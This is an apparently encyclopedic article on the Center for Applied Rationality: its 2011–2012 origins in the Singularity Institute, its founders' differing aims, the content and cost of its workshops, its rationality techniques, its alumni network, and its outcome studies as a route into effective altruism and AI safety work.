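# The Center for Applied Rationality's Workshops as a Route into Effective Altruism and AI Safety

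## How CFAR grew out of the Singularity Institute, 2011–2012

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs multi-day workshops on clearer thinking and better decisions. It grew out of the Singularity Institute, a research charity concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and began work under its own name in 2012. According to co-founder Anna Salamon's *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), around 1,900 people have attended a CFAR programme lasting at least four and a half days. Some later took jobs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or went into research on the risks of AI. Funders, staff and critics have argued for years about whether this was the workshops' purpose or a side effect. Part of the answer lies in the founders' differing aims in 2011 and 2012.

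### The institute and its audience in 2011

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and some documents from 2011 and 2012 now show the newer name on its website.

The institute set out its central argument in its *Strategic Plan* (2011). Machines overtake people in one domain after another, and once they are better than people at designing AI, they can improve their own designs. Intelligence far beyond the human level could follow quickly, in an "intelligence explosion". The resulting systems could bring enormous gains if their goals are stable and beneficial, but otherwise they could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. People in the field call the possibility of such a catastrophe AI risk. Existential risk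 is a wider term that covers anything that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, including engineered plagues. The institute's research was on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals stay good for humanity however capable it becomes.

In 2011 the Singularity Institute described itself as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Salamon, who entered the field in 2008, estimates that about twenty people were working on the problem at that time, together putting in the hours of perhaps five full-time workers.

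The institute did have an audience, though. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places the beginnings of the modern rationalist community in the same years, first around the blog Overcoming Bias and then around LessWrong, a website where readers post and debate their own essays. By 2011 LessWrong had over 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in more than twenty places. Members of this community use "rationality" to mean both forming accurate beliefs and acting in ways that achieve one's goals. They draw on probability theory, decision theory and the psychology of bias, and much of their discussion is about applying these ideas to ordinary life.

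GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, had been running for a few years by 2011, but their supporters settled on the name "effective altruism" only around the end of that year. In its plan, the institute wrote of "optimal philanthropy" instead. It listed the people who practised it, along with humanists and critical thinkers, as communities with similar values that it ought to get to know better. In 2011, the alliance between effective altruists and people worried about AI was still something the institute planned to work on.

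The institute openly explained in the plan that it cared about these audiences because rationalists had been a critical source of its money and talent. It meant to recruit supporters through LessWrong. It also wanted to encourage better thinking in the wider world, because it needed a "larger community of critical thinkers for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising". No other sentence from the period links rationality training to recruitment so directly. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute similarly wrote that it had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, in order to have a community of supporters and a pool of potential researchers.

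### Two camps in one summer

By early 2011 the institute had been hosting visiting fellows for over a year. In March Jasen Murray, who ran that programme, announced a more ambitious one in *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011). It would last ten weeks, from June to mid-August, six days a week, with room, board and airfare paid. Participants would meditate and practise betting at the right odds and learning from what other people know. They would learn to draw, both to notice detail and to find that a seemingly magical skill is learnable. To build social courage, they would make requests they knew others would refuse. Murray promised to run controlled comparisons between training activities and keep the ones that worked. At the end some of the group would go to Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. Apart from the institute's name, nothing in the announcement concerned AI.

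LessWrong readers liked the idea but doubted the plan. One calculated that ten weeks on an army training schedule came to 660 hours, asked what could possibly fill them, and advised starting with a single week. Others disliked the military metaphor, and one warned that an immersive programme can have cult-like effects unless people know in detail beforehand what they are consenting to.

The institute soon added a one-week version, partly because the house it had rented for the Boot Camp came with a free week at the start, and readers had been asking for something shorter. In April Salamon announced a camp for 28 May to 4 June in Berkeley, under the title *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011). The instructors were Salamon, Luke Muehlhauser (who became the institute's executive director that November) and Divia Melwani. Tuition, food and a shared room were free.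 The institute received 112 applications for just over twenty places, while the Boot Camp had room for ten.

Judging by the timetable, this was mostly a self-improvement course. Of the sixteen three-hour sessions, eight were on rationality, including how to make rough numerical estimates and apply probability theory to daily life. Five were on "social effectiveness", which included body language, fashion and a trip to clothing shops. The other three were on the institute's cause, existential risk, starting with AI. Participants could also book private meetings about their careers, starting a local LessWrong group, or getting into research on existential risk.

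Salamon had also explained why an AI institute would pay for the camp. To reduce existential risk, the institute needed more rational, effective people, some to train for the research, some to fund it, and others to use their influence. Earlier ventures such as the visiting fellowships had shown that inviting people could be fruitful. A donor asked in the comments how graduates were supposed to reduce existential risk, and whether there was a long-term plan. One reply was that people who got something out of the week would be far more likely to donate for the rest of their lives, even if they never did any research. Someone else remarked that donations would at least be easy to measure. A third reader was uncomfortable with running a camp to raise donations and proposed, apparently half in jest, to stick to "the party line about raising the sanity waterline", a LessWrong phrase for improving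 the general standard of reasoning.

These were readers' comments, not policy, but they show that the purpose of the training was visibly unclear before CFAR existed, and that the people most likely to attend were already joking about it.

Before the Boot Camp began, someone speaking for the institute also defended the camps more broadly, arguing on LessWrong that the real goal was a better world and that Friendly AI was only the most promising route to it. The writer said the camp would find people who cared about improving the world and help them work out correctly what needed doing. These people would also act as a check on the institute's sanity. The writer conceded that an AI institute running such courses might confuse the public, in which case the programme could become its own organisation.

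### From Feynman Foundation to CFAR

The Singularity Institute's August 2011 plan listed an opportunity to "spin off rationality training to another organization" so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI, and the spin-off soon followed. Under the heading of improving its own organisation, the institute resolved to encourage a new body that would teach in the style of the two camps.

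The institute's strategic plan did not list the new teaching organisation under its strategy for mobilising people and money, which is evidence against the view that the organisation was created simply for recruiting. The plan gave focus as the benefit of the spin-off. However, the strategy for mobilising people and money did include the wish for a larger pool of critical thinkers to recruit from, and an organisation teaching people to think critically would plainly serve that aim. A reader of *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, the LessWrong post that presented the plan, asked why the institute was keeping the Singularity Summit, its annual conference on future technology, if it wanted to focus. (It sold the conference the following year.) Another guess among readers was that rationality courses might one day pay for themselves in every major city, and would then take up the institute's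 attention if it still ran them.

The corporation that became CFAR already existed when the institute published this plan. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, compiled mostly by Issa Rice, dates its articles of incorporation to 18 July 2011, during the Boot Camp. It was then called the Feynman Foundation, presumably after the physicist Richard Feynman. CFAR's *Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 also gives 2011 as the year of formation, and lists California as the legal home.

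Sources disagree on when the IRS approved CFAR's tax exemption. Rice's timeline dates the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) approval to 26 July 2011, eight days after the articles of incorporation, which would be unusually fast. The entry *Center for Applied Rationality* on 501c3lookup, a directory built on IRS data, gives a ruling date of June 2012. The most likely explanation is that exemption letters carry two dates, the date of the letter and the date the exemption takes effect. For example, the IRS (2010) dated its letter to the Litquake Foundation, a San Francisco charity, 15 June 2010 but made the exemption effective from 30 September 2009. If CFAR's letter followed the same pattern, which is an inference, the IRS ruled in June 2012 and backdated the exemption to July 2011, and a later reader mistook the effective date for the approval date.

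CFAR's *Official Records* gives 2012 as the year the organization was founded, as does the mission statement quoted in the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Both 2011 and 2012 are defensible, because the corporation dates from 2011 and the team, the name and the work date from 2012.

For its first months the new organization was little more than a shell. Murray resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity that also involved improving people's effectiveness, as Muehlhauser explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. The ten-week format ended when he left. In December 2011, *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute*, by the institute's Michael Anissimov, still described a "Rationality Org" that the institute hoped to spin off the next year. By early 2012 the plan was to gather a team, rely on the institute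 for support and become independent some months later.

On 29 March 2012 the group offered prizes to LessWrong readers for exercises that teach particular thinking skills, and on the same day Salamon announced three camps for the summer. The 2011 camp had been about "Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk", but the new ones were called "Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness". On 8 May the institute published the final name, Center for Applied Rationality, in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012). The first camp opened three days later and lasted a weekend. A second weekend camp followed on 22–24 June. On 10 July the directors amended the articles to replace "Feynman Foundation" with the new name, and the longest camp ran for eight days from 21 to 28 July. CFAR later followed up the summer's participants for a year alongside a randomised control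 group, which gave it its first research data.

In August, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) ran for a week at the University of California, Berkeley, for mathematically gifted high-school students. It somewhat resembled a two-week summer programme that the institute's 2011 plan had proposed if fundraising grew by $500,000. The institute had wanted to introduce young people from the mathematics and computing olympiads to decision theory and related research, and perhaps find talent for its own team. SPARC had a similar audience and a broader syllabus. It is hard to establish whether SPARC grew out of that proposal, but the resemblance matters because the institute hoped to hire gifted young mathematicians.

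In its first year, CFAR was formally independent but still relied on the Singularity Institute in practice. The institute launched CFAR's website together with its own new one, and told its supporters about both in its July 2012 newsletter. ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, a page that collects the organisation's tax filings, lists revenue of $90,493 for 2012, of which $70,493 came from donations and $20,000 from programme fees. Expenses were $3,219, too little to run three residential camps and prepare a staff, so someone else must have paid most of the cost, probably the institute. In 2013 CFAR spent $644,478 and had nine people on its payroll, so that was its first year as a functioning employer, although the institute had already called it "now-separate" in December 2012.

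### Four founders and two purposes

CFAR names four founders. Julia Galef was a writer and co-host of *Rationally Speaking*, a podcast about science and scepticism. Michael Smith, who goes by Valentine, came from mathematics education. Andrew Critch was finishing a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley. Salamon came from the institute. The 2013 filing lists Salamon, Galef and Smith as officers, each with a salary of $42,000 a year.

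Galef and Smith joined to build a cause-neutral organisation, one that would teach people to think and choose well without steering them towards any one problem. A graduate who cured a disease, ran a better company or just made fewer bad decisions would count as a success.

Two accounts of how the work on CFAR began both trace Salamon's involvement to AI risk, but they differ in emphasis. Jennifer Kahn reported in the *New York Times* in 2016, in a passage that Timelines Wiki reproduces, that Yudkowsky had found people dismissive of AI risk and unable to think clearly about it, and that in 2011 Salamon "volunteered to figure out how to overcome that problem". In Kahn's account, rationality training was a way to overcome other people's resistance to the institute's message. Salamon, writing in 2025, recalls taking up CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to provide a community in which people working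 on AI risk "could be less alienated from our surroundings". In this account, CFAR was meant first to help the people already doing the work, who felt cut off from nearly everyone they knew because the danger did not register with those people.

The two accounts are compatible, and AI is not incidental in either. If the people around you can't take your life's work seriously, teaching them to think about such things addresses both their dismissiveness and your isolation. Salamon was recalling events thirteen years later, after changing her mind about much of what CFAR had done, so her version should carry a little less weight than the April 2011 announcement, which was about getting people to do, fund and promote the work.

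Founders with such different purposes could work together because of a theory about reasoning. It held, roughly, that people dismiss the case for AI risk before examining it because it is abstract, concerns an event without precedent, and sounds like science fiction. If that reaction comes from ordinary errors of thought, such as judging a claim by how odd it sounds, then training that reduces those errors in general would also reduce them here. A person who reasons better and wants to do good would compare problems by their size and by how few people are working on them, and AI risk would look important on both counts. Changing one's career on the strength of an argument also takes nerve and organisation, which the camps tried to teach as well.

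The institute's research was another reason to train people. The institute listed precision among the values in its 2011 plan, believing that the most important problems have one exactly correct answer in a large space of plausible ones. A crowd of enthusiastic supporters does not help much with such a problem, but a few people who can tell a sound argument from one that merely feels sound might help a great deal, and would be worth an expensive week of training each.

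Part of the theory's appeal was that nobody had to decide in advance which causes to support. Galef, Smith and Salamon could all teach people to reason and let them choose, though Salamon could expect a good number to choose AI. If the institute was wrong about AI, better reasoners would presumably find the mistake, which would also be valuable.

LessWrong readers immediately saw one of the plan's weaknesses. No one had shown that the techniques made people more successful, in research or elsewhere, so the institute was proposing to solve one unsolved problem, making people markedly more rational, as a step towards solving another, making AI safe. The reply was that the camps were cheap and that it would be crazy not to try.

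A more serious difficulty is that better reasoning is only one possible explanation for the results. According to the theory, people who learn to reason better will move towards AI risk. But the 2011 camps took people who had already read at least some of Yudkowsky's essays and housed them with the institute's staff for a week or more. The mini-camp also gave them nine hours on existential risk and an offer of career advice. If they then went to work on AI, the cause might be improved reasoning, but it might also be their prior interests, new friends, or admiration for the instructors. Critics of LessWrong have argued, less charitably, that the emphasis on rationality in general drew in people who would have walked away from talk of an AI apocalypse.

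The founders' purposes also conflict when resources are scarce. Suppose a workshop has one place left, and the applicants are a hospital manager who makes hundreds of consequential decisions a year and a 22-year-old mathematician who has read about AI risk. A cause-neutral organisation has a good case for choosing the manager, but someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on just twenty people will want the mathematician. The organisation faces the same choice whenever it allocates follow-up time or appeals to donors.

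In its 2013 tax filing, CFAR described its mission in terms that both camps among its founders could accept. It would develop tools for clear thinking and teach them to people who "show promise in using said tools to philanthropic ends". The description does not mention AI, but it implies that CFAR would select people who intended to do good rather than teach all comers, without saying what doing good involves. A tax form is a poor guide to strategy, but the vague wording suited an organisation whose founders had not agreed on its mission. Salamon has since admitted to mishandling their differences.

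### Three ways to read the beginning

One could see CFAR as a school of general reasoning that produced AI researchers as a by-product. Galef's and Smith's reasons for joining support this view, as do the timetable of the 2011 mini-camp and the removal of existential risk from the title in 2012. If this view is right, we would expect instructors to have chosen participants and spent time on them without much regard to AI, and participants' later careers to reflect who happened to apply. An audience drawn from LessWrong would have produced some AI researchers anyway.

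The opposing view is that CFAR recruited from the start. The evidence for it is what the institute wrote in 2011 about critical thinkers for use in recruiting, and Salamon's explanation of why the institute paid for the camp. On this view, the change of title looks cosmetic. A few alumni at MIRI are not enough to support this view, because it implies that staff attention and donors' money went to likely AI researchers in the first years, well before anyone at CFAR said so publicly.

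Another possibility is that CFAR began with mixed purposes and one gained on the other over time. Some founders wanted a school, at least one wanted help with AI risk, and their shared theory let them put off choosing. This is a fairly accurate description of 2012, since the founders' aims differed. The claim that the balance later shifted needs separate evidence of a visible change in whom CFAR admitted, what it ran and how it described itself to the people paying for it.

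## What the paid workshops and mentoring consisted of

CFAR's main product from 2012 to 2020 was the mainline workshop, a residential retreat for paying participants, whatever their interests. CFAR says in *About* (2025) that it ran about sixty workshops in those years. Salamon gives the same figure for retreats "of various kinds" in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), so the sixty probably include programmes for alumni and for particular professions. Timelines Wiki lists seven mainline workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015. Most took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. CFAR first taught in Europe in November 2014, in Britain. In late 2017 it ran two workshops in Prague with help from local effective altruists (CFAR, 2017).

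### Four and a half days in a shared house

In *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)* (2013), Galef offered three days of classes, six hours a day in groups of four to six, followed by an optional day of practice. By 2018 the standard length was four and a half days, according to *Manage your personal autopilot* (2018) by Duncan Sabien, then CFAR's curriculum director. Salamon puts the usual size at about 25 guests, while an older CFAR page quoted on Timelines Wiki gives 32 as typical and 60 as the upper end.

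The most detailed timetable is CFAR's *Sample Schedule*. It covers the workshops CFAR has run since 2025, which include some new classes but keep the earlier daily structure. On the first evening guests register and meet the instructors, who open with a talk about what rationality is. The instructors reject the "straw Vulcan", the cold, emotionless thinker of popular fiction, and say they want people to use quick intuitions as readily as careful deliberation. Everyone then writes a "bugs list" of things in their own life that they want to fix, start or achieve. Over the following days, guests practise on items from their lists. A guest learning to plan, for example, might work on a stalled thesis or an unfiled tax return, and may go home with it partly finished.

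Classes run from nine the next morning until dinner at about twenty past six, with breaks and a long lunch. Instructors teach each class several times a day to small groups, usually of eight when there are 24 guests, and reshuffle the groups so that everyone gets to work with everyone else. Many exercises are for pairs. In "pair debugging", for instance, one person describes a problem from the bugs list while the other asks questions and suggests things to try.

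The evening of the second full day is for comfort-zone expansion, or CoZE. Participants who want to join devise small experiments on themselves, such as asking a stranger for something or singing in public, and compare what happens with what they had feared. On the last day, participants apply the techniques to whatever seems most worth doing, and the workshop ends with short talks and a party. Scheduled activities end at 9:00 or 9:30 each night, but conversations continue. CFAR tells applicants to expect more than twelve hours a day of classes and conversation, as well as communal meals and shared bedrooms.

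Salamon thinks this works because people spend the first two days getting used to a particular set of strangers, which leaves two and a half for unusually earnest conversation, and because they allow themselves to think in a new way when they can see others doing it. Muehlhauser, a guest at the March 2013 workshop, made a similar point in his report under Galef's announcement. He wrote that the classes only explained the basic tools, and that most of the value came from working out with teachers and alumni how to apply them. He already knew all the instructors, worked in the same office and had taught for CFAR himself, but he still called the workshop one of the most useful weekends he had ever had. As the head of MIRI, he was not a disinterested witness. He also wrote that he would probably send nearly all of MIRI's staff to a workshop, so at this stage people were moving from AI risk into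 CFAR's classes, and possibly also in the other direction.

The same intensity has risks. Sabien, who worked at CFAR for three years, argued in the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that people are vulnerable when they set aside their normal habits of thought, and more so on an isolated retreat where instructors clearly have higher status than guests. Salamon now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first.

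The fee was $3,900 throughout, including food and lodging, although in 2013 guests who skipped the practice day paid $3,400. The workshop became cheaper in real terms, since Salamon reckoned that $3,900 in 2012 was worth about $5,500 in 2025. A full workshop of 25 people paying full price would have brought in $97,500. When a LessWrong reader asked in 2013 whether the fee paid for the workshop or for keeping CFAR running, one reply said that it covered the venue, the search for participants and the development of the classes, and that the earliest workshops had run at a loss. Another said the venues and food were great but not worth $1,000 a night. Guests who felt the workshop wasn't worth the fee could ask for a full refund. Scholarships lowered the price for many students, and some effective altruists paid little or nothing.

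The best-known outside account of a workshop is Jennifer Kahn's *The Happiness Code*, published in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2016. Kahn described a workshop in the summer of 2015 that brought about three dozen people, mostly programmers in their twenties, to a rented house in San Leandro, a suburb of San Francisco. The article opens with Smith, one of CFAR's founders, introducing the comfort-zone exercise with a short lecture on identity. Smith told the room that people assume they act as they do because of who they are, but that what they do can also change who they are.

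Kahn reported that CFAR did not usually advertise and that people heard about it through LessWrong or from colleagues, usually at technology companies. This affects how to interpret any later count of alumni who work on AI, because many participants came from places where people already talked about AI risk. Kahn also wrote that MIRI had provided CFAR's original funding and that the two shared an office in Berkeley. This supports the guess that MIRI paid for most of the 2012 camps.

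Readers reacted very differently to the article. In *Debug My Brain* (2016), the San Francisco news site SFist quoted Kahn's comparison of the workshops to a "college-dorm cram session" and urged self-described rationalists to stop paying for them. The writer called CFAR's people "charlatan-sounding types" but conceded that Facebook and the Thiel Fellowship, a grant programme for young entrepreneurs, had hired them. The person who started LessWrong's thread on *The Happiness Code* thought the piece "mostly quite positive", apart from some eye-rolling at the link with Yudkowsky and at people who took cryonics and polyamory seriously.

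### The techniques as procedures

Participants took home a printed handbook, which CFAR meant mainly as a reference for people who had already attended (CFAR, 2021). In it, CFAR says it aims for simple techniques that could apply to "anyone's problems and goals", and it does not single out a cause. Some of the techniques came from academic psychology, and others from studying effective people or from the instructors' own failures. Staff tried new classes on one another and on volunteers, then kept, changed or dropped each class.

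A trigger-action plan is a way of building a small habit. A person chooses something they want to do more often, then finds a specific event they can see, hear or feel that reliably happens just before the right moment to do it. They pair that event with an action small enough to do at once. For example, the vague intention "I'll be better at following up" could become the plan "when I close my laptop after a meeting, I write down what I promised." Finally, the person rehearses the sequence in their head several times so that the event brings the action to mind. According to *What are Trigger-Action Plans (TAPs)?*, a beginner's guide by someone who learned the technique at CFAR, the result should be a habit that takes no conscious thought.

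This technique has the best research behind it. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed it in the 1990s as "implementation intentions". The handbook's chapter on it, *Trigger-Action Planning*, cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, in which people who made such plans did better than comparison groups by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. This is strong evidence for if-then plans, but weaker evidence for CFAR's class, which the studies did not test, and it is not evidence about the rest of the curriculum.

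"Inner simulator" is CFAR's name for the part of the mind that makes quick predictions, such as where a ball will land or how a colleague will take a remark. The class teaches people how to use it deliberately and when to distrust its predictions. Its main use is checking plans. Participants imagine that the date has passed and the plan has failed, then notice how surprised they are. If they are not surprised, they ask what went wrong, change the plan to prevent it, and imagine the failure again, repeating this until failure would shock them. CFAR calls this Murphyjitsu, after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will.

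Muehlhauser used Murphyjitsu on his insomnia in his first follow-up session with Salamon. He was sleeping well only one or two nights a week. When he imagined his new sleep routine failing, he saw himself working late and becoming too tired to walk home to his good mattress. So he set himself a limit of half past twelve, left a jacket at the office, worked out that a taxi would be worth the money, and rehearsed calling one. He reported sleeping well almost every night after that, though he was writing only weeks after the workshop.

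The inner simulator learns from experience, so it predicts familiar events such as late nights at the office well but is unreliable for events without precedent. AI risk has no precedent, so the warning about when to distrust gut predictions was an important part of the class for the founders' purposes.

Double crux is a procedure for two people who disagree. A crux is a reason for your belief that would change your mind if it turned out to be false. Each person lists their reasons and asks of each one whether they would still hold their view if it were wrong. The two then compare lists and look for a shared crux, which is a claim that one accepts and the other rejects, and that would change either person's mind about the original question if they turned out to be wrong about it. They then investigate that claim instead of continuing the original argument.

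Suppose two friends disagree about whether one of them should do a doctorate. After ten minutes they may find that their disagreement depends on whether a certain kind of laboratory ever hires people without one, and they can ask such a laboratory. In late 2016, Galef started a project to hold conversations of this kind between effective altruists and people in technology and universities. CFAR invited a dozen alumni to an experimental workshop on this method of finding what a disagreement depends on in January 2019.

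Goal factoring is a way of examining something you do or are thinking of doing. LessWrong's entry on *Goal Factoring* gives a small example: someone who goes to the gym for exercise and browses Facebook for company could play tennis with a friend and get both. A full version goes roughly like this:

1. Write down the action.
2. List every benefit you hope to get from it, including the embarrassing ones, and everything about it that puts you off.
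3. For each benefit, look for other ways to get it, and ask whether the action really provides it.
4. For each thing that puts you off, decide whether it is a real cost or something you could remove.
5. Imagine that you have all the benefits by other means and have given up the action. If you still feel reluctant, the list is missing something, so add it and repeat the steps.
6. Choose the combination of actions that gets you most of what you want.

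The handbook's chapter on *Goal Factoring* rates the evidence for the technique as "anecdotally strong" and says that it does not come from any particular body of psychological research. The technique also serves a different purpose from the others. The first seventeen days of Hammertime, a thirty-part online course in CFAR's methods, are about getting better at achieving one's goals. The lesson for day eighteen, *Goal Factoring*, is about deciding which goals to have, and it recommends making a detached decision about the largest ones before committing fully to them.

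Hamming questions are named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who is said to have asked colleagues what the most important problems in their field were, and then why they were not working on them. At a workshop, guests ask themselves what the most important problems are in the areas they care about, what main obstacle stands between them and their goals, and why they are not dealing with it now. After dinner they can join a Hamming circle, in which a few guests and staff give each person in turn their full attention and help them make a plan.

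### A career choice, step by step

A hypothetical example shows how these last two techniques work together. A 27-year-old software engineer at an advertising company has been offered a promotion to team leader, and her bugs list includes the line "decide about the promotion". In the goal factoring class, she writes down what she hopes to get from it: a higher salary, her father's respect, practice at managing people, staying near her friends at work and, last and only faintly, being useful to the world. She dislikes the prospect of more meetings and less programming.

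She goes through the benefits one by one. The extra money is for a deposit on a flat, and her present salary would get her there a year or so later. Her father would probably respect any job he could describe to his friends. She could learn to manage people in plenty of places, and she would see her friends anyway. But she can't say how the promotion would make her useful, and her present job doesn't make her useful either. Then she imagines that the company has withdrawn the offer but she has everything else on the list, and she notices that she feels relieved.

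So far she has only learned about herself. In the Hamming circle that evening, someone asks what the most important problem is in the area she cares about. "Being useful" isn't an area, so the others ask whom she wants to be useful to and how she would compare one problem with another. She mentions global poverty, housing costs in her home town, and AI risk, which she once read some essays about. It occurs to her that programmers might be in demand in that field. Her bottleneck turns out to be that she has never spoken to anyone who works on any of these problems. One of the others works on AI and offers to introduce her to a colleague. She goes home with a trigger-action plan: when she sits down on the train on Monday morning, she will write to one person in each field.

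Nobody has told her what to work on. Through goal factoring she found a goal that nothing in her life was serving. The Hamming question was about the most important problem, which encouraged her to compare problems by their size, and the founders expected AI risk to rank high in such a comparison. But the problems she considered came from her reading and from the people in the circle. Among nurses and teachers, she might have left with an introduction to a hospital. Another engineer might go through the same steps, find that he really wants money for his children, and take the promotion. By CFAR's stated aims, that would also count as a success.

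This makes the curriculum poor evidence about whether CFAR was recruiting. Instructors could have taught the same classes whether or not they wanted recruits. The difference would have been in which guests were chosen, who sat with them in the evenings, and which contacts they kept afterwards.

### Mentors, follow-up calls and the alumni network

Salamon writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that a workshop typically had about twelve staff and volunteers for 25 guests. The schedule for the closing session lists mentors separately from instructors and other volunteers. Outside class, staff and volunteers took part in Hamming circles and pair debugging, and guests could bring them problems over a meal or late in the evening.

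Mentoring continued after the workshop. In 2013 Galef offered six weeks of one-to-one follow-ups with staff. Muehlhauser explained that people might need them because they finish the workshop with fifty exciting new things to do and should attempt only a few, with help from whoever is following up with them. By 2016 the follow-up had grown to six group video calls, four individual sessions with staff or trained volunteers, and a practice partner from the same workshop. CFAR now includes four free coaching calls in the price. In September 2020, after the pandemic had stopped the workshops, it began testing a separate coaching programme that did not require attending one.

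CFAR also trained new instructors. According to its newsletter, by August 2019 it had completed the first phase of that year's instructor training and was taking 20 candidates into the second and final phase. The candidates worked on "quests", which required them to master and improve core parts of the curriculum.

Every guest also joined the alumni network. In 2013 Galef said it had several hundred people and promised invitations to all future alumni events, parties and online forums. Staff would try to introduce alumni to people from other workshops they might like or want to work with. CFAR counted 909 workshop alumni in July 2017. Some came back as volunteers, and others helped renovate the permanent venue that CFAR opened in 2018 at Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. The network had a volunteer council to settle disputes between members. CFAR disbanded the council in September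 2018 because it had made poor decisions about allegations of sexual harassment and manipulation by someone in the community, and apologised for failing to supervise it properly.

For someone curious about AI safety, the alumni network may have been more useful than any class. If Muehlhauser carried out his plan, the network included most of MIRI's staff. CFAR's employees were also offering to make introductions. The hypothetical engineer would have needed luck to meet an AI researcher in her Hamming circle, but as an alumna she could have met one over years of parties and mailing-list threads.

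### What CFAR measured

By the spring of 2013, LessWrong readers were asking for evidence that the workshops worked. Galef had told them that the material had not yet been tested in rigorous long-term studies. One reader pointed out that even camps claiming to cure homosexuality have glowing testimonials, and asked how CFAR would rule out the boost people get from any self-help weekend. Another proposed that CFAR sell some cheap places on a course that might be either the real one or a string of impressive-sounding platitudes, then compare what the two groups had achieved after six months or a year.

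CFAR was already running a more modest experiment. It had randomly chosen which of a group of applicants to admit to its 2012 summer camps, and it surveyed both the admitted and the rejected applicants, as well as their friends, before the camps and about a year later. Dan Keys, who led this research, reports the main result in *2015 Longitudinal Study*. Attendees gained significantly in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, the tendency to see problems as solvable and oneself as able to solve them. Keys cautions against relying too heavily on this result because the sample was small and the survey measured many things, which makes a false positive more likely and tends to exaggerate any effect that does reach significance.

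CFAR also interviewed the 2012 applicants on intellectual topics and tried to score the quality of their reasoning. The scores were so unreliable that CFAR did not repeat the interviews a year later. That was a loss, because the founders' theory was about better reasoning. CFAR had still not published the trial's full results when the second study came out, a decision Keys later considered a mistake.

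The second study was larger and had no control group. It covered the 196 people who attended a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 and filled in a survey about a week beforehand. Their average age was just under 27. CFAR sent them a second survey about a year later, which 135 (69%) completed, and Keys compared each person's two sets of answers.

He reports the changes as effect sizes (*d*), which express the average change as a fraction of the spread of scores before the workshop. A change of 0.3 would move a person from the middle of the group to the 62nd percentile. Of 24 outcomes, 13 improved by a statistically significant amount. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about one.

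| What improved after about a year | Effect size (*d*) | Established measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | No |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | No |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | No |
| How often people find a useful new technique | 0.34 | No |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | No |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Motivation during working hours | 0.24 | No |
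| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | Yes |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with romantic life | 0.15 | No |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | Yes |

The five largest effects all come from questions that were not part of any established scale. Some of these questions may have been closer to what the workshop taught, but a workshop can also teach people which answer sounds good. Keys puts less weight on two of the largest effects for this reason, since CFAR's instructors tell people that it is wise to plan for obstacles and to get their emotions working for them. The established measures improved too, by between 0.12 and 0.24. They include self-efficacy and emotional stability, which had also improved in the randomised trial, so the two studies together are better evidence of a small, real gain in these traits than either is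 alone.

Income and hours of work stayed about the same. So did satisfaction with friendships and the number of people participants could confide in, although Salamon puts new friendships first among the good signs from the workshops. Romantic life improved, mainly because the share of people in a relationship rose from 58% to 67%. Participants were no more likely than before to have a friend point out something they could improve, and they had no more conversations about how to be more effective.

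Keys also found no improvement in reasoning. The survey tested for four common errors. Keys gave each question to half of the guests before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw the same question twice. This left too few answers to detect three of the errors at all, let alone a change in them. The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop, 34% of those asked got it right, and a year later 43% of the other half did, a difference that could easily be chance. A single puzzle is a poor measure of anyone's judgement.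 CFAR therefore had evidence that its alumni were happier and better organised, but none that they reasoned better.

On a combined score of the measures that had improved, the average gain was 0.54, in units of how much individual changes varied. If the 61 people who did not reply had gained nothing, the true average would be about 0.37. Keys thought this too pessimistic, with good reason. For the last two workshops, CFAR kept contacting people until 42 of 48 had answered, and the average gain in that group was still 0.54.

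The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Keys left one out because it would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year. The participants were young and keen on self-improvement, so they might have improved anyway. But Keys points out that most of these traits do not normally rise during a person's twenties, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year, compared with 0.24 in the survey. He also compared people by the gap between their two surveys, which ranged from about six months to a year and a half. If they had been improving steadily for other reasons, those with longer gaps should have gained more, but they did not.

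That test does not settle the matter, because people may sign up for a workshop when they are at a low point. Most of them would then feel better within a few months whatever they did, and their gains would look just as flat over time as the ones Keys found. Keys asked his colleagues whether participants tend to arrive at a high or a low point. Five replied, all saying they were guessing, and their average answer was very slightly on the high side. CFAR could have got a better answer with little effort by surveying people who had been offered a place but could not make the dates.

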